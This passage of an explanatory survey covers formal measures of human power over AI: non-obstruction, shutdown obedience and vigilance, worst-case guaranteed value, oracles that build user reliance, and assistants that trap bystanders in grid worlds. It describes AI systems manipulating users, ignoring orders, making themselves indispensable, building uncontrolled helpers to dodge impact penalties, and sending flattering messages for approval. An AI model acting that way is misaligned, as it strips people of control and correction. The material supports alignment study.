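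In the one-move garden, the gardener scores 0.78 with a robot that shares her goals. If her goals change and the robot keeps the watering time it chose for the old ones, she scores 0.62, the same as with a robot whose goals were never related to hers.

The identical-goals score measures a kind of power held by someone who can have a new AI made for each new goal. A developer may be able to do this, but a user who receives the finished AI usually can't, and neither can a developer who finds out too late that the AI has the wrong goal.

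### Non-obstruction

Turner proposed a condition in 2020 that builds the change of goal into its definition. An AI is *non-obstructive* with respect to a set of goals S if turning it on does not lower the human's attainable utility for any goal in S. In symbols, for every goal P in S:

V_P(on | π) ≥ V_P(off | π)

Here π is the AI's policy, which stays the same for every goal. V_P(on | π) is how well the human can expect to achieve goal P after turning the AI on, and V_P(off | π) is how well they can expect to achieve it without the AI. Both values assume that the human acts as they would if they had goal P, including any mistakes.

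Turner's example is a small game with the same structure as Nora's field. The human first chooses whether to turn the AI on. If the AI stays off, the human chooses between donuts and dogs. If it is on, the AI chooses among donuts, dogs and pancakes, and the game ends.

An AI that always chooses pancakes obstructs every goal that ranks donuts or dogs above pancakes. With uniform rewards, that is two-thirds of all goals. An AI that always chooses donuts obstructs only the goals that rank dogs above donuts, which is half of all goals. Every AI in this game obstructs some goals, because the human has no move after turning it on. If we add a move in which the human states a preference and the AI carries it out, the AI obstructs no goals.

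The condition is stricter than a rule against lowering the human's average score. Suppose Nora's AI follows her orders nine times out of ten and otherwise picks an outcome at random. Her average rises from 2/3 to 0.725. But if an orchard is worth 1 to her and the other outcomes are worth nothing, she could have had 1 on her own and now expects about 0.93, so the AI obstructs that goal. An AI that obstructs no goal in S cannot lower her average, whatever the distribution over S.

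The condition also identifies some manipulation without defining it. Turner imagines a customer who asks an AI for help choosing shoes and ends up with blue ones regardless of their original preferences. The AI hasn't taken or blocked anything, but the customer's preferences no longer affect the result, so most customers do worse by their original preferences than they would have alone.

Turner presents non-obstruction as the main reason to want *corrigibility*, which he defines as the AI letting people correct it and not manipulating them. An AI can have either property without the other. For example, an AI that hurts one random person a day but never resists correction is corrigible, though no one would want it. An AI that gives people a great deal of power and then can't be corrected may still be non-obstructive. Turner still favours building AIs that people can correct, because it would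 be hard to know in advance that an uncorrectable one was harmless.

### Objections to the off-world comparison

The comparison depends on what would happen without the AI. If some other AI were about to destroy the world, an AI that killed everyone first would lower nobody's attainable utility. If people would respond to a failed start by launching a nearly identical AI, their attainable utility would be almost the same whether or not the first one started. Turner's answer is to take the "off" case as what people could achieve through their own efforts over a limited period, such as a month or a year.

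Non-obstruction doesn't help if people's own efforts would go badly wrong. Suppose that, without the AI, they would mistakenly and permanently commit the world to one narrow goal. The result would be excellent for that goal, and a non-obstructive AI would have to do at least as well by it, however badly other goals fared. It would have to prefer a plan that gains 1 for that goal and nothing for any other to a plan that loses 1 for that goal and gains 10 for all the rest.

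A similar problem arises when the AI knows something the human doesn't. Suppose two goals look the same to a person now, so they would follow the same plan for either. That plan is ideal for the first goal but only 40% as good for the second. The AI knows of a compromise that is 99% as good for the first goal and much better than the current plan for the second. If telling the person would lead them to adopt the compromise, the strict condition forbids the AI from telling them, because someone with the first goal would lose 1%.

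Turner doubted that people's prospects without the AI would be so lopsided, but accepted that a rule against any loss was too strict. He suggested requiring the AI to leave people with, say, at least 98% of what they could have achieved without it. This would allow the compromise and still rule out Nora's AI that ignores one order in ten, but it would also allow an AI that ignores one in a hundred.

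Another proposed repair is to compare the AI's effects with what people would achieve if they knew everything it knows. This stops the AI from meeting the standard by withholding useful facts. But if the standard also assumes that people will act on all that knowledge once the AI is on, the AI could still meet it by creating a situation in which only a perfectly informed person would do well and a real person would meet disaster. Using people's real behaviour avoids this, but nobody can calculate how a person would act under every goal they might have. Turner agrees, and says he meant non-obstruction as a way of thinking about what AIs do to people, not as a rule for an AI to follow.

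An AI's speed is a bigger problem for corrigibility than for non-obstruction. Suppose Nora wants an orchard, and her AI stops the moment she tells it to but can dig a lake in the hour she spends at lunch. She can correct it in principle, but by the time she returns she has lost the orchard. Non-obstruction counts this loss because it depends on what actually happens to her. If the AI worked slowly enough for her to keep correcting it, she might even gain from it, since each correction would bring its work closer to what she wanted.

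### Obedience, vigilance and caution

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, turned part of this argument into theorems. They consider only one correction, which is shutting the AI down. In their model, the AI acts first and may influence the human. The human then either asks it to shut down or does not, and the AI decides how to respond. They define three properties:

- **Obedience.** If the human asks for shutdown, the AI and any agents it has built shut down. Formally, P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1, where S = 0 is shutdown and H = 0 is the request. The "do" means that we impose the request, so the AI must obey even requests the human would never actually make.
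- **Vigilance.** The human asks for shutdown whenever, on the information they have, they would expect to be better off with the AI shut down. A vigilant human may ask more often than necessary.
- **Caution.** Shutting the AI down would leave the human with an expected utility of at least zero, where zero is a neutral level that the modeller chooses.

Vigilance is a property of the human, but the AI can destroy it by lying or support it by explaining its plans. If an AI is obedient and cautious and ensures vigilance, the human's expected utility is never below zero. Whenever continuing would be worse than shutdown, the human asks the AI to stop and it does, so the human does at least as well as if the AI always shut down. Caution means that always shutting down would give the human an expected utility of at least zero.

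Carey and Everitt then prove that an AI is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive under every change in the human's goals and behaviour that leaves their vigilance intact. Michael Dennis had suggested, in response to Turner, that corrigibility might be the only way to be non-obstructive. The theorem confirms this only in part, since non-obstruction requires obedience and vigilance but not caution. If the AI would ignore even one order, the guarantee fails, because ignoring that order would be very harmful under some possible goal.

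Their baseline differs from Turner's. Turner compares having the AI on with never turning it on, while they compare letting it continue with shutting it down after it has acted. Suppose Nora's AI begins by stripping the topsoil, so that the field is worthless unless the AI finishes the job. It then makes whichever outcome suits its own independent goal. It would stop if she asked, but that would leave her with nothing, so she has no reason to ask. She averages 1/2, which is better than shutdown but worse than the 2/3 she could have had without the AI.

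The AI has made itself indispensable. Carey and Everitt point out this loophole, and the caution condition closes it. If zero stands for what Nora could have achieved on her own, the AI fails that condition when it strips the soil. An AI that is obedient, supports her vigilance, and is cautious in this sense for every goal in the set would also meet Turner's condition.

### An AI that knows what its principal wants

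The need for obedience is less obvious if the AI already knows what the person wants. Carey and Everitt test this with a chatbot whose user may or may not benefit from talking to it. One version does not manipulate the user and shuts down on request. Another manipulates the user, works out what they want, and does the opposite of what they say. This version still shuts down whenever the user would be better off without it, which makes it *shutdown aligned*.

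Now suppose the user's goal changes and they want the chatbot to do as they say. The manipulative version still does the opposite, which gives the user a utility of −1, compared with 0 if it had shut down. Shutdown alignment therefore does not imply non-obstruction.

The manipulative chatbot complicates the earlier test because, unlike the AI that always digs a lake, it does respond to some changes in what the user wants. But it acts on its own interpretation of the user, and nothing the user says can overrule that interpretation. In Nora's case, an AI that learned her wishes from her diary and ignored her orders would give her a score of 3/4, the same as an obedient AI. But if it misread the diary, she couldn't correct it with an order, as she could an obedient AI.

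An AI that is uncertain about the person's values has less freedom to ignore instructions. Carey and Everitt prove conditions under which a shutdown-aligned AI must ensure that the human is vigilant and must obey any shutdown request the human actually makes. The result holds when the AI is cautious, can reliably bring about its own shutdown, doesn't shut down in every case, and can never rule out that shutdown is best when the human has asked for it or has failed to be vigilant.

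Their guarantee for obedient AIs has gaps too. An AI might cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. A vigilant human would let it continue because the cure outweighs the harm. The AI can therefore gain power improperly and still meet all three conditions. Vigilance and caution also refer to the human's true utility, and a developer who knew that utility could have the AI maximise it directly. Carey and Everitt accept this and suggest approximations, such as having AI advisers debate the merits of a plan before a human decides.

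Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, go further and propose that an AI's single overriding objective should be to empower designated human principals to guide, correct and control it. On this approach, giving Nora what she wants is not enough, because her instructions have to bring it about.

That objective is hard to write down safely. Harms had earlier tried to score a principal's power by the difference her instructions make, but later found a serious flaw in the formula, which Nora's field can illustrate. The formula uses a case where Nora has one goal but gives the instructions that would suit another. Her score is how well that other goal is met in this case, minus how well it is met when her instructions match her real goal. With an obedient AI, the score is 3/4 − 1/2 = 1/4.

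Suppose the AI can also poison the field, an outcome worth 0 under any goal, and can tell what Nora really wants. It could obey her when her instructions don't match her real goal and poison the field when they do. This policy scores 3/4 − 0 = 3/4, three times the obedient AI's score. But people's instructions usually match their goals, so this AI would usually poison the field. Harms has since discarded the formula.

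### An AI that passes power to a helper

An AI can also be a principal, which is a problem for Turner's attainable utility preservation. This method penalises an AI for changing its own ability to pursue other goals, but *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (Armstrong, 2020) shows how an AI can avoid the penalty by building a second agent.

In his example, a robot wants to reach a blue button. It receives a penalty if it becomes better able to reach a red button than it was at the start, eight steps away. If reaching the red button gives a reward of 1 and γ = 0.9, that reward is worth 0.43 at the start and 0.9 from an adjacent square. A short corridor to the blue button passes the red one, so a robot with a large penalty takes a long detour.

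But the robot can build a helper from nearby parts and send it down the short corridor. When the helper is next to the red button, the robot is still eight steps away. The penalty stays at zero because it depends on what the robot could do if it pursued the red button.

This works only if the robot gives up some control. If it could order the helper to go south and be obeyed, the robot would in effect be one step from the red button, and the penalty would apply. The robot therefore builds a helper that already has the goal of reaching the blue button and does not obey orders about the red one.

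Like the AI that always digs a lake, the helper shares its principal's goal but would not follow a change in it. Nora had good reason not to count that kind of AI as part of her power, since she might change her mind or turn out to want something else. The robot loses little by leaving its helper uncontrolled, because it has programmed the helper with its own goal. A penalty that counts only abilities the robot could redirect towards other goals misses what the robot and its helper can achieve together for their shared goal.

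How much freedom the helper gains depends on the penalty's baseline. When the penalty compares the robot's position with the starting position, the helper still can't press the red button without triggering the penalty. If the helper were about to press it, the robot could collect the button's reward just by waiting, so the robot's measured ability would rise. The restriction is weaker than before because the helper can be able to press the button as long as it doesn't.

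A common alternative compares each action with doing nothing for one step, and it restricts the helper even less. The robot programs the helper to stand still for two turns and then act freely. At every stage of this work, the robot can reach the red button fastest by walking there itself, so its ability to reach the button never changes. Once the helper is running, the robot does nothing forever. Its penalty is then always zero, whatever the helper does.

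A penalty for losing ability is harder to evade than a penalty for gaining it. Armstrong considers a robot that has to give its own legs to the helper. If the helper is independent, the robot can no longer reach the red button and is penalized. The robot can avoid the penalty by building a helper that obeys it, because the robot then keeps its ability through the helper. So an AI can use a helper to become stronger than the penalty was meant to allow, but not to become weaker.

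The robot doesn't need a helper. If it locks its own joints so that it can't turn while walking, it can walk straight past the red button without ever being able to step onto it. Armstrong concludes that any penalty based on an agent's possible future actions gives the agent a reason to restrict those actions in advance.

The measure could count the helper's abilities as well, but this requires defining a helper. Armstrong points out that a boulder rolling down the corridor would also pass the red button. Asking what would happen if the boulder decided to turn south makes little sense, and a helper with fixed programming can't decide to turn either. Counting everybody's abilities would remove the need to define a helper, but it would also penalise an AI for making people more capable.

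Turner tried penalising the AI for becoming better able to achieve its own main goal, because a helper is worth building only if it serves that goal. Armstrong described a way round this too, though Turner notes that Ofer had pointed out the problem first. The AI programs the helper to hold the AI back for one turn if the helper is finished on schedule, but not if it is finished a turn late. Working on the helper and pausing for a turn then leave the AI equally well placed, so a penalty based on the difference between them is zero. Turner considers this one of the main unsolved problems with the method.

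The difficulty extends to other safety methods. An older proposal, utility indifference, gives an AI a compensating reward when people shut it down, so that it has no reason to seek or avoid shutdown. Carey and Everitt note that such an AI may still build agents that don't shut down when it does. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* includes a version of attainable utility preservation as one of five objectives in a strict order of priority. The other four are deference, keeping the off-switch available, truthfulness and a limited reward for the task.

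If we measure the human's abilities, we don't have to decide who counts as a helper. If Nora's AI built an independent machine that took over her field for a goal unrelated to hers, the AI's own score might not change. Nora's score would fall from 2/3 to 1/2, just as it would if the AI did the digging itself.

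## Power a person can secure whatever the AI does

Nora scores 3/4 with an AI that follows her goal, but only while it goes on following it. Her *guaranteed value* for a goal is the most she can secure whatever the AI does. To find it, we take each plan open to her, work out the result if the AI responded in the worst way for her, and pick the plan whose worst result is best:

W_u(s) = maximum over π of [minimum over σ of V_u(s | π, σ)]

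Here s is her situation, u is her goal, π is her plan and σ is the AI's plan. V_u is how well she can expect to achieve the goal when she and the AI follow those plans.

Suppose an orchard is worth 0.9 to Nora, a meadow 0.5 and a lake 0.2. If she can dismiss the AI before it starts work, she can plant the orchard herself, so she can secure 0.9. If she has permanently handed over the field, a hostile AI could dig the lake and leave her with 0.2. The values in the table are averages over all the goals she might have.

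| Arrangement | Nora's score if the AI follows her goal | Nora's guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|
| She can dismiss the AI | 3/4 | 2/3 |
| She has signed the field over | 3/4 | 1/4 |

If she lets the AI work, its POWER is also 3/4 in both rows, so only the guaranteed value shows what she gave up by signing.

When the gardener chose the bed that did better under its worse watering time, she secured a value that averaged 28/60. She could secure 30/60 on average by picking the bed at random with well-chosen probabilities, as long as the robot had to set the watering time without seeing her choice.

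Guaranteed value does not depend on the AI's current policy. In the valley where the AI can override the resident, her guaranteed value is only 1/3, whether the AI leaves her alone, pursues an independent goal or already gives her the worse outcome. By contrast, Li and Dennis's measure of the AI's power over her fell as her position got worse.

### Freedom as non-domination

Some political philosophers think Nora loses freedom when she signs, even if the AI always does as she asks. The best known is Philip Pettit, who in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* equates freedom with *non-domination*, which means not being subject to another's will, even a benevolent one. Isaiah Berlin had compared a free choice to a set of open doors. Pettit adds that there must be no doorkeeper who could close one. A doorkeeper who never closes a door still has "standby" control, because people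 pass through only as long as the doorkeeper allows it.

The traditional example is a slave with a kindly master. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* describes a slave who learns to read his master's moods and so suffers less interference over time. He is better off, but it seems wrong to say he is becoming freer. On this view, the remedy is to reduce the master's power or the slave's dependence, not to improve the master's character. Likewise, a right to dismiss her AI raises Nora's guaranteed value, but making the AI friendlier does not.

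Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies Pettit's view to an AI far more intelligent than people. It would dominate people even if it cared about them, because they could not stop it if it changed its mind. They would be free only if it could not act against their interests, and Sparrow doubts that anyone could build in that limit. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, replies that the same argument would give us reason not to want a perfectly good God to exist, so anyone who would welcome such a God must reject one of Sparrow's premises. Luck suggests that being dominated by a friendly AI might not be so bad. They disagree about how much a low guarantee matters when things are going well, and measuring the guarantee cannot settle that.

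Guaranteed value also only approximates non-domination. In an example of Pettit's, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Andrea gives Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return it only on 24 hours' notice. Her guaranteed value for the goal of having a drink tonight falls to zero, but Bob does not dominate her, because he is carrying out her instructions. Pettit's definition of domination also considers how difficult or dangerous it would be to interfere. A neighbour who would go to prison for flooding Nora's field has less dominating power than one who could flood it without being punished, but both reduce her guaranteed value equally.

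### How likely the worst case is

The most common complaint about worst-case measures is that they ignore probability. *Freedom as non-domination, robustness, and distant threats* discusses an example by the philosopher Gerald Gaus. A former Soviet general in Ukraine kept a battery of nuclear missiles in working order through the 1990s as a hobby. He never fired them, and nobody he could hit had heard of him. Gaus accepts that people were less secure than they thought, but finds it absurd to say that they were also less free, and that they became freer when the general gave up the missiles.

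Pettit responds to such worries by treating existing and future powers differently. If someone already has the power to interfere, the mere possibility that they will use it threatens freedom, but a power they might acquire later counts only if they are likely enough to acquire it. The general therefore still threatens freedom, because he already has the missiles. *Distant threats* accepts that conclusion and argues that it is useful, because such cases expose gaps in the institutions meant to protect people.

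The modeller also has to specify whose actions the guarantee protects against, such as one AI's. Simpson (2017) argues in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* that a people strong enough to resist its government must also be strong enough to dominate any individual. If the minimum in the formula covered everything that all other people could do together, almost everyone's guaranteed value would be close to the worst possible outcome.

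Even then, guaranteed value alone would be a poor guide to Nora's decisions. Suppose the AI has a 1% chance of being hostile and will otherwise follow her goal. If she signs the field over, her expected value is 0.745, which is more than the 2/3 she could get alone. She should refuse only if the chance of hostility is above 1/6, but her guaranteed value if she signs is 1/4 whatever that chance is.

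But nobody may know the chance, and it could rise after she has signed. Guaranteed value is useful because it doesn't depend on an estimate of the AI's intentions, though it does require an accurate account of what the AI can do, which can also change.

### An AI that can only give advice

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, studies an *oracle*, an AI that only answers questions. People can ignore its answers, which may make it look safe, but they may gradually come to follow them without checking. In Oberman's example, a driver starts by checking an assistant's directions but stops because they are usually right. A year later, the driver follows every turn and could not reconstruct the route alone.

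Oberman wants definitions of power that meet four conditions:

1. They do not depend on a probability distribution over goals, because the person has one actual goal.
2. They track the ability to change outcomes, and not how good the available outcomes already are.
3. The AI's power is zero when its messages have no effect, and equals that of an AI acting directly when the person always complies.
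4. They allow a subtraction that gives the person's loss, which is the gap between what they could have attained at the start and what they attain in the actual course of events.

He rejects POWER because it needs a goal distribution and because it can be high for an agent with no influence. The robot locked in the cellar, for example, has a POWER of 1/2 although nothing it does has any effect. Empowerment avoids both problems, but a loss of empowerment in bits does not measure how well people can still achieve what they want.

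Oberman instead begins with the set of futures a person can bring about. For each policy, he records the share of discounted time the person would spend in each state taking each action. One situation gives at least as much power as another if its set of attainable futures contains the other's. Equivalently, the person can do at least as well there for every possible goal, so the comparison needs no goal distribution. If Nora can already plant an orchard or a meadow and learns to drive a digger, she can also make a lake, and her power rises. If she learns to make lakes but forgets how to plant meadows, the ordering does not rank her new situation against her old one. Oberman similarly declines to rank a wealthy person who is housebound against a poor one who can travel.

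Taken literally, the ordering never ranks one starting state above a different one, because a person whose goal is to be in a particular state now is always better off starting there. POWER avoids this problem by leaving out the current state's reward. The problem doesn't affect Oberman's results, because they compare the same state at different levels of reliance on advice.

Once an AI can influence events, the futures open to a person depend on what it does. Oberman therefore defines *human power* as the value the person is guaranteed for each possible goal u, whatever the AI does. He writes this as W_u(x, ε), where x is the state of the world and ε is the share of the person's behaviour that follows the AI's advice. He presents this worst-case measure as a mathematical version of Pettit's idea, because it accounts for what the AI could choose to do, whether or not it does it.

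Most of his later results use only the guaranteed value for the person's original goal. This value has the same weakness he finds in POWER. It is high for someone locked in a room with everything they want, even though that person can't change anything.

The *oracle's power* is how far it could move the world from the course it would take if the person acted alone:

Dev(x, ε) = maximum, over ways of advising, of the distance between the advised course and the default course

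The distance is the largest difference in any event's probability between the two courses, again weighted by discounted time. If a driver would always take the motorway but follows advice on 30% of trips, an adviser who always recommends the coast road moves the driver by 0.3. The figure would be the same if the adviser always recommended driving off a cliff. Oberman accepts this because he wants to measure how much an adviser could change, and he uses the measure of human power to account for harm.

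### How reliance grows

Two equations describe the interaction. The first gives the probabilities of the next state:

next state ~ (1 − εₜ) × T₀(xₜ) + εₜ × D(xₜ, mₜ)

With probability 1 − εₜ, the person does what they would have done anyway, which leads to the next state according to T₀. With probability εₜ, they act on the message mₜ, and D gives the result. The second equation updates their reliance:

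εₜ₊₁ = (1 − δ) × εₜ + η(mₜ) × (1 − εₜ)

Here η is how strongly a message builds reliance, and δ is how quickly reliance fades. Flattering or engaging messages have a high η. If reliance is 0.2 and does not fade, a message with η = 0.1 raises it to 0.28. The same message adds less when reliance is higher, because there is less behaviour left to influence. If every message has η = 0.1 and δ is 0.05, reliance approaches 2/3.

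Oberman proves that relying more on the oracle never raises the person's guaranteed value for any goal, and may lower it. The proof assumes that the oracle can recommend anything the person might do, with the same results as if they had done it unprompted. This assumption, called *echo*, is plausible for a chatbot that can write any text.

The proof works because an oracle with more influence can imitate one with less. Suppose a person follows the oracle's advice half the time. The oracle can have the same effect as if they followed it only 20% of the time by sending the harmful message with probability 40% and otherwise recommending an action drawn from the person's own plan. The person then acts on harmful advice 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% of the time and follows their own plan the other 80%, either on their own or on the oracle's advice. The worst an oracle can do at 50% reliance is therefore at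 least as bad as the worst it can do at 20%.

The result can fail without echo. For example, if a navigation system could recommend only routes better than any the driver could find, relying on it more would raise the driver's guaranteed value.

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a person who relies on advice at level ε can secure at least what they could get alone minus ε/(1 − γ)². This limit on the loss is weak over long periods. With γ = 0.9, the most anyone can collect is 10, and a reliance of 5% allows a loss of up to 5.

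The definition of the guarantee also holds the person's reliance at its current level. If the advice later makes them more reliant, they may be able to secure less than the guaranteed amount.

### When building reliance pays

An oracle may have a reason to build reliance even if it has no interest in power. Oberman supposes that its reward each round is the user's approval, and that users who rely on it more rate the same answer more highly. It can either give the most helpful answer or send a message that cultivates reliance but earns slightly less approval now:

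approval for the helpful answer = q + αε

approval for the cultivating message = q − c + αε

Suppose reliance starts at zero and never fades. One cultivating message costs c now and adds αη to the approval in every later round. With discounting, this extra approval is worth αηγ/(1 − γ), which exceeds c when:

γ > c/(αη + c)

Below this *patience threshold*, the oracle's best policy is to always give the helpful answer. Above it, the best policy is to cultivate in every round until reliance reaches a certain level and then stop. With α = 1 and c = η = 0.1, the threshold is 1/2. The oracle stops once reliance reaches 1/3 if γ = 0.6, 8/9 if γ = 0.9 and about 0.99 if γ = 0.99. In the last case, stopping does little to help the person, who by then follows almost all of the oracle's advice.

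The threshold also depends on how long the oracle's memory of the user lasts. In Oberman's main example, a person repeatedly chooses between a hard task they value and an easy alternative. They would always do the hard task on their own, but both kinds of message recommend the easy one. Cultivating works slowly (η = 0.01), and the example sets α = 1, c = 0.1 and γ = 0.95. Reliance returns to zero at the end of each session.

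In a 15-round session, a cultivating message in the first round adds about 0.097 to later approval, less than the 0.1 penalty for sending it. In a 16-round session, it adds about 0.102. The best oracle therefore never cultivates in 15-round sessions but does in 16-round ones, although its reward formula is the same in both.

The change at the threshold is small. In a 16-round session, the best oracle would send only one cultivating message, which raises reliance to 1%. In a 100-round session, it would start with 54 cultivating messages in a row and bring reliance to about 42%. The example is therefore good evidence that the length of a relationship can create the incentive, but not that 16 rounds are dangerous.

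It also depends on cultivation losing the oracle some approval. If users like flattery at least as much as a helpful answer, c is zero or negative, and the oracle gains by cultivating in any session of more than one round. Even an oracle that cares only about the current round (γ = 0) would then have no reason to avoid cultivation.

### Which safeguards limit the loss

Oberman divides the person's loss at any time into three parts:

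loss = harm from past steering + guarantee lost through reliance − credit for an adviser that behaves better than the worst case

Past steering covers changes to the world that leave the person with worse options even if they stop listening. Because of the credit, a helpful adviser can cancel out the lost guarantee. In the two-task example, suppose reliance is 40% but the oracle always recommends what the person would have done anyway. They still get 1 per round, but their guaranteed value is only 0.6. The credit is 0.4, so the total loss is zero. The total therefore measures how well the person is doing, and only the guarantee reflects the doorkeeper's presence.

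The safeguards that Oberman compares affect different parts of this sum.

| Safeguard | Limits the lost guarantee? | Removes the incentive to cultivate? | Undoes past steering? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking reliance once, at launch | No | No | No |
| Capping reliance permanently | Yes | Not if the cap leaves room to cultivate | No |
| Resetting reliance regularly | Not in general | Yes, if sessions are short enough | No |

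A check at launch fails because the conversation changes the quantity it measured. Checking each message against the person's current reliance does not help either. No message can shift their next step by more than that reliance, so every message passes, even as reliance rises towards 1.

A permanent cap limits the lost guarantee, but it has to be tight. With γ = 0.95, a cap of 5% allows a loss of up to 0.05/0.05² = 20, which is everything the person could have had. Damage can also build up under a cap. Suppose the world is in a good state, and any harmful advice the person follows makes it permanently bad. With a cap of 5% and harmful advice every round, the chance that the world is bad after 50 rounds is about 92%.

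It is unclear who would enforce a cap. Oberman notes that the people running an institution would use such systems themselves, so their own reliance could weaken the institution. Resets are easier to impose, but they erase useful memory and do less for someone who already trusts the AI at the start of each session or comes to trust it quickly.

### What the model leaves out

Oberman acknowledges that using a single number for reliance is a severe simplification. A reliance of 30% could mean that someone follows advice on 30% of decisions of every kind, or on every decision about money and none about anything else. In the second case, the person could lose their savings but not their health. Reliance also grows in the model whether or not the advice is good. Real users may stop listening after a bad recommendation, which would make sustained harm harder than it is in the model.

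The person's own plan never uses the advice. A real driver told to leave the motorway might guess that there is traffic ahead and choose a third route. Oberman shows that someone who could use messages this way would have a guaranteed value at least as high, so his figures overstate that person's loss. It is an open question whether greater reliance always lowers that person's guarantee, although the guarantee is the same for both kinds of person when reliance is 0 or 1. These results assume that the person draws the best possible conclusions from the advice. A driver who drew the wrong conclusion about the traffic could do worse than one who ignored the advice.

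The model also assumes that people stay as capable of acting alone as they were at the start. If Nora leaves all the planting to an AI for ten years, she may keep the right to dismiss it but no longer know how to grow an orchard. Her fallback would then be worth less than 2/3, and neither a cap nor a reset would restore it.

Finally, the person's goals never change in this setup. Advice could persuade Nora to want a lake instead of the orchard, and she would then freely choose the lake even if she could still secure the orchard. Her guaranteed value for the old goal would be unchanged, and her guaranteed value for the new one would not show how she came to have it. Oberman leaves this kind of influence to future work.

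## Power of bystanders and of whole populations

An AI can raise the power of the person it serves while lowering that of a *bystander*, someone it affects but does not serve. For example, a hospital robot might line up supply trolleys where a nurse can reach them and so block a patient's way to the lift. Any measure of human power would give the nurse a higher score, but it would show the patient's loss only if it were applied to the patient too.

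*When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025; since revised as *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*) studies this problem in AI assistants that maximise one user's empowerment, meaning how much the user's actions determine what happens next. Other researchers had proposed that objective because an assistant can pursue it without guessing what the user wants. They had mostly tested it with only one person present, which is rarely the case in homes and hospitals. Yang and colleagues quote Henry Evans, a quadriplegic user and researcher of assistive robots, who says patients will not regularly use a device unless it also makes their caregiver's life a lot easier.

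### Measuring a bystander's loss

Yang and colleagues define a bystander's loss as the bystander's total discounted empowerment with a *reference assistant*, which acts at random, minus the total with the trained assistant. If the loss is positive, the trained assistant has disempowered the bystander.

Yang and colleagues want to measure effective empowerment, but the assistant doesn't know which policy a person follows, so the program estimates something simpler. It fixes a person's first action, moves everyone at random for the remaining steps, and records where that person ends up. The score is the number of bits that the first action reveals about the final position. This score can exceed effective empowerment, although Yang and colleagues call it a lower bound. For example, the robot that always walks from the study to the kitchen has an effective empowerment of 0, but it would score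 1 bit over one step if the program assumed it moved at random.

They also prove a lower limit on the loss. An action is a *trade-off* if it raises the user's empowerment and lowers the bystander's, each by at least some fixed amount. Then:

bystander's loss ≥ (extra trade-off actions × smallest loss from each) − largest offsetting gain

The extra actions are those the trained assistant takes beyond what the reference assistant would, with later ones discounted. The offsetting gain is any benefit to the bystander from everything else the trained assistant does differently. If the extra actions total 4 after discounting, each taking at least 0.5 from the bystander, and the offsetting gain is at most 1, the bystander loses at least 1.

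This follows almost directly from the theorem's assumption that the harm outweighs the offsetting gains. The size of the user's gain doesn't appear in the limit. The gain matters only because it gives an assistant that optimizes for nothing else a reason to choose such actions. The account of where trade-offs come from is more informative. For example, closing a passage is a trade-off if it helps the user but the bystander needs that passage. The theorem doesn't show how often a trained assistant will make such trade-offs.

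### Boxes in a corridor

To find out, the researchers built a set of small grid worlds called Disempower-Grid. The user and the bystander each earn a reward for reaching a star. In some grids, they must touch a key first. Both can stand on the star at once, so one person's success doesn't prevent the other's. Only the assistant can move the boxes in the grid, but it doesn't know where either person wants to go.

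In the first of four example grids, the assistant can push and pull boxes. The user starts in a corner with little room to move, and the bystander starts with more empowerment. The assistant learned to push a box into a hallway, which freed the user and trapped the bystander. Stepping aside without pushing the box would have helped the user just as much. The assistant could also have pulled the box back, but it never did, because nothing in its objective depended on the bystander.

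An assistant that could push boxes but not pull them helped the user less and harmed the bystander about as much. A third assistant, which had no body and could move any box on the grid, also disempowered the bystander. The fourth could also freeze the bystander for four steps, and did so more and more as training went on. People in these grids can't walk through each other, so freezing the bystander presumably helped keep the user's way clear.

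The pattern held in all four grids when the researchers replaced empowerment with the number of places the user could reach, or with either of two measures of variety in the user's final positions. Across eight combinations of objective and capability, the rate of disempowerment ranged from 27% to 96%, and more capable assistants did not always do more harm. Results for the push-only assistant suggest one reason is that an assistant that can pull boxes can undo harm as well as cause it. Removing that ability may therefore hurt the user a lot while doing little to protect the bystander.

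The high rates partly reflect the layouts. The random grid generator starts the user in a confined spot with boxes alongside and keeps the other boxes off the bystander's shortest route, so the user has much to gain and the bystander has much to lose. Yang and colleagues say that the user doesn't have to start out trapped, but that the effect requires a bottleneck, such as a hallway that only one person can pass through at a time. The rates are good evidence that this kind of harm is common where there are bottlenecks, but we can infer little from them about how common it would be in a real home.

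What the two people wanted made less difference. The researchers made 110 variations of the first grid by moving only the keys and goals. The bystander lost empowerment in 106 of them. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway, where the assistant could not push the box.

### Serving both people

An obvious remedy is for the assistant to maximise the sum of both people's empowerment. In those 106 layouts, this raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of cases and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander's reward rose, but the user's fell compared with an assistant that served only the user. These fuller results are less encouraging than the same researchers' 2025 conference abstract, *When Empowerment Disempowers in Multi-Agent Assistance*, which had described versions of empowerment that help one person without harming another.

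Still, the user lost only part of the gain from the assistant's help. In one layout that Yang and colleagues illustrate, both people did considerably better with the joint assistant than with a random one. The user's loss seems reasonable if it avoids trapping anybody, though Yang and colleagues leave open whose interests an assistant should serve. They also doubt that the method would work with many bystanders, because the assistant would need to know what each of them can do.

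### The reference assistant and the people

Whether an assistant counts as harmful depends on what it is compared with. Suppose a bystander has 2 bits of empowerment with no assistant, 1.5 with a random one that sometimes pushes a box in the way, and 1.6 with the trained one. The trained assistant counts as a slight improvement over the random one, although the bystander would be better off with no assistant. Non-obstruction could detect this loss because it compares each person's prospects with what they would be if the AI were off. In the grid with the freezing action, a random assistant would sometimes freeze the bystander too, so using it as the reference may understate the harm.

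The simulated people always take the shortest route to their goals, which they find with the A* algorithm. They never ask the assistant to move a box, and they never hurry out before the hallway closes. Real bystanders can complain, and an assistant that listened might do them less harm. The simulated people's simplified behavior affects the reward figures most. The empowerment estimates assume random movement from each position, so people's habits affect those estimates only through the positions people reach.

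### From one goal to everyone's power

The sum of two people's empowerment is the same whether each has 3 bits or one has 5 and the other has 1. Heitzig and Potham propose an AI whose sole objective is a measure of long-term human power that treats these cases differently. They published it in 2025 and revised it in 2026 in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. The AI does not try to learn what anyone actually wants. It uses a model of how people would behave for each goal they might have, and the revised objective has five steps:

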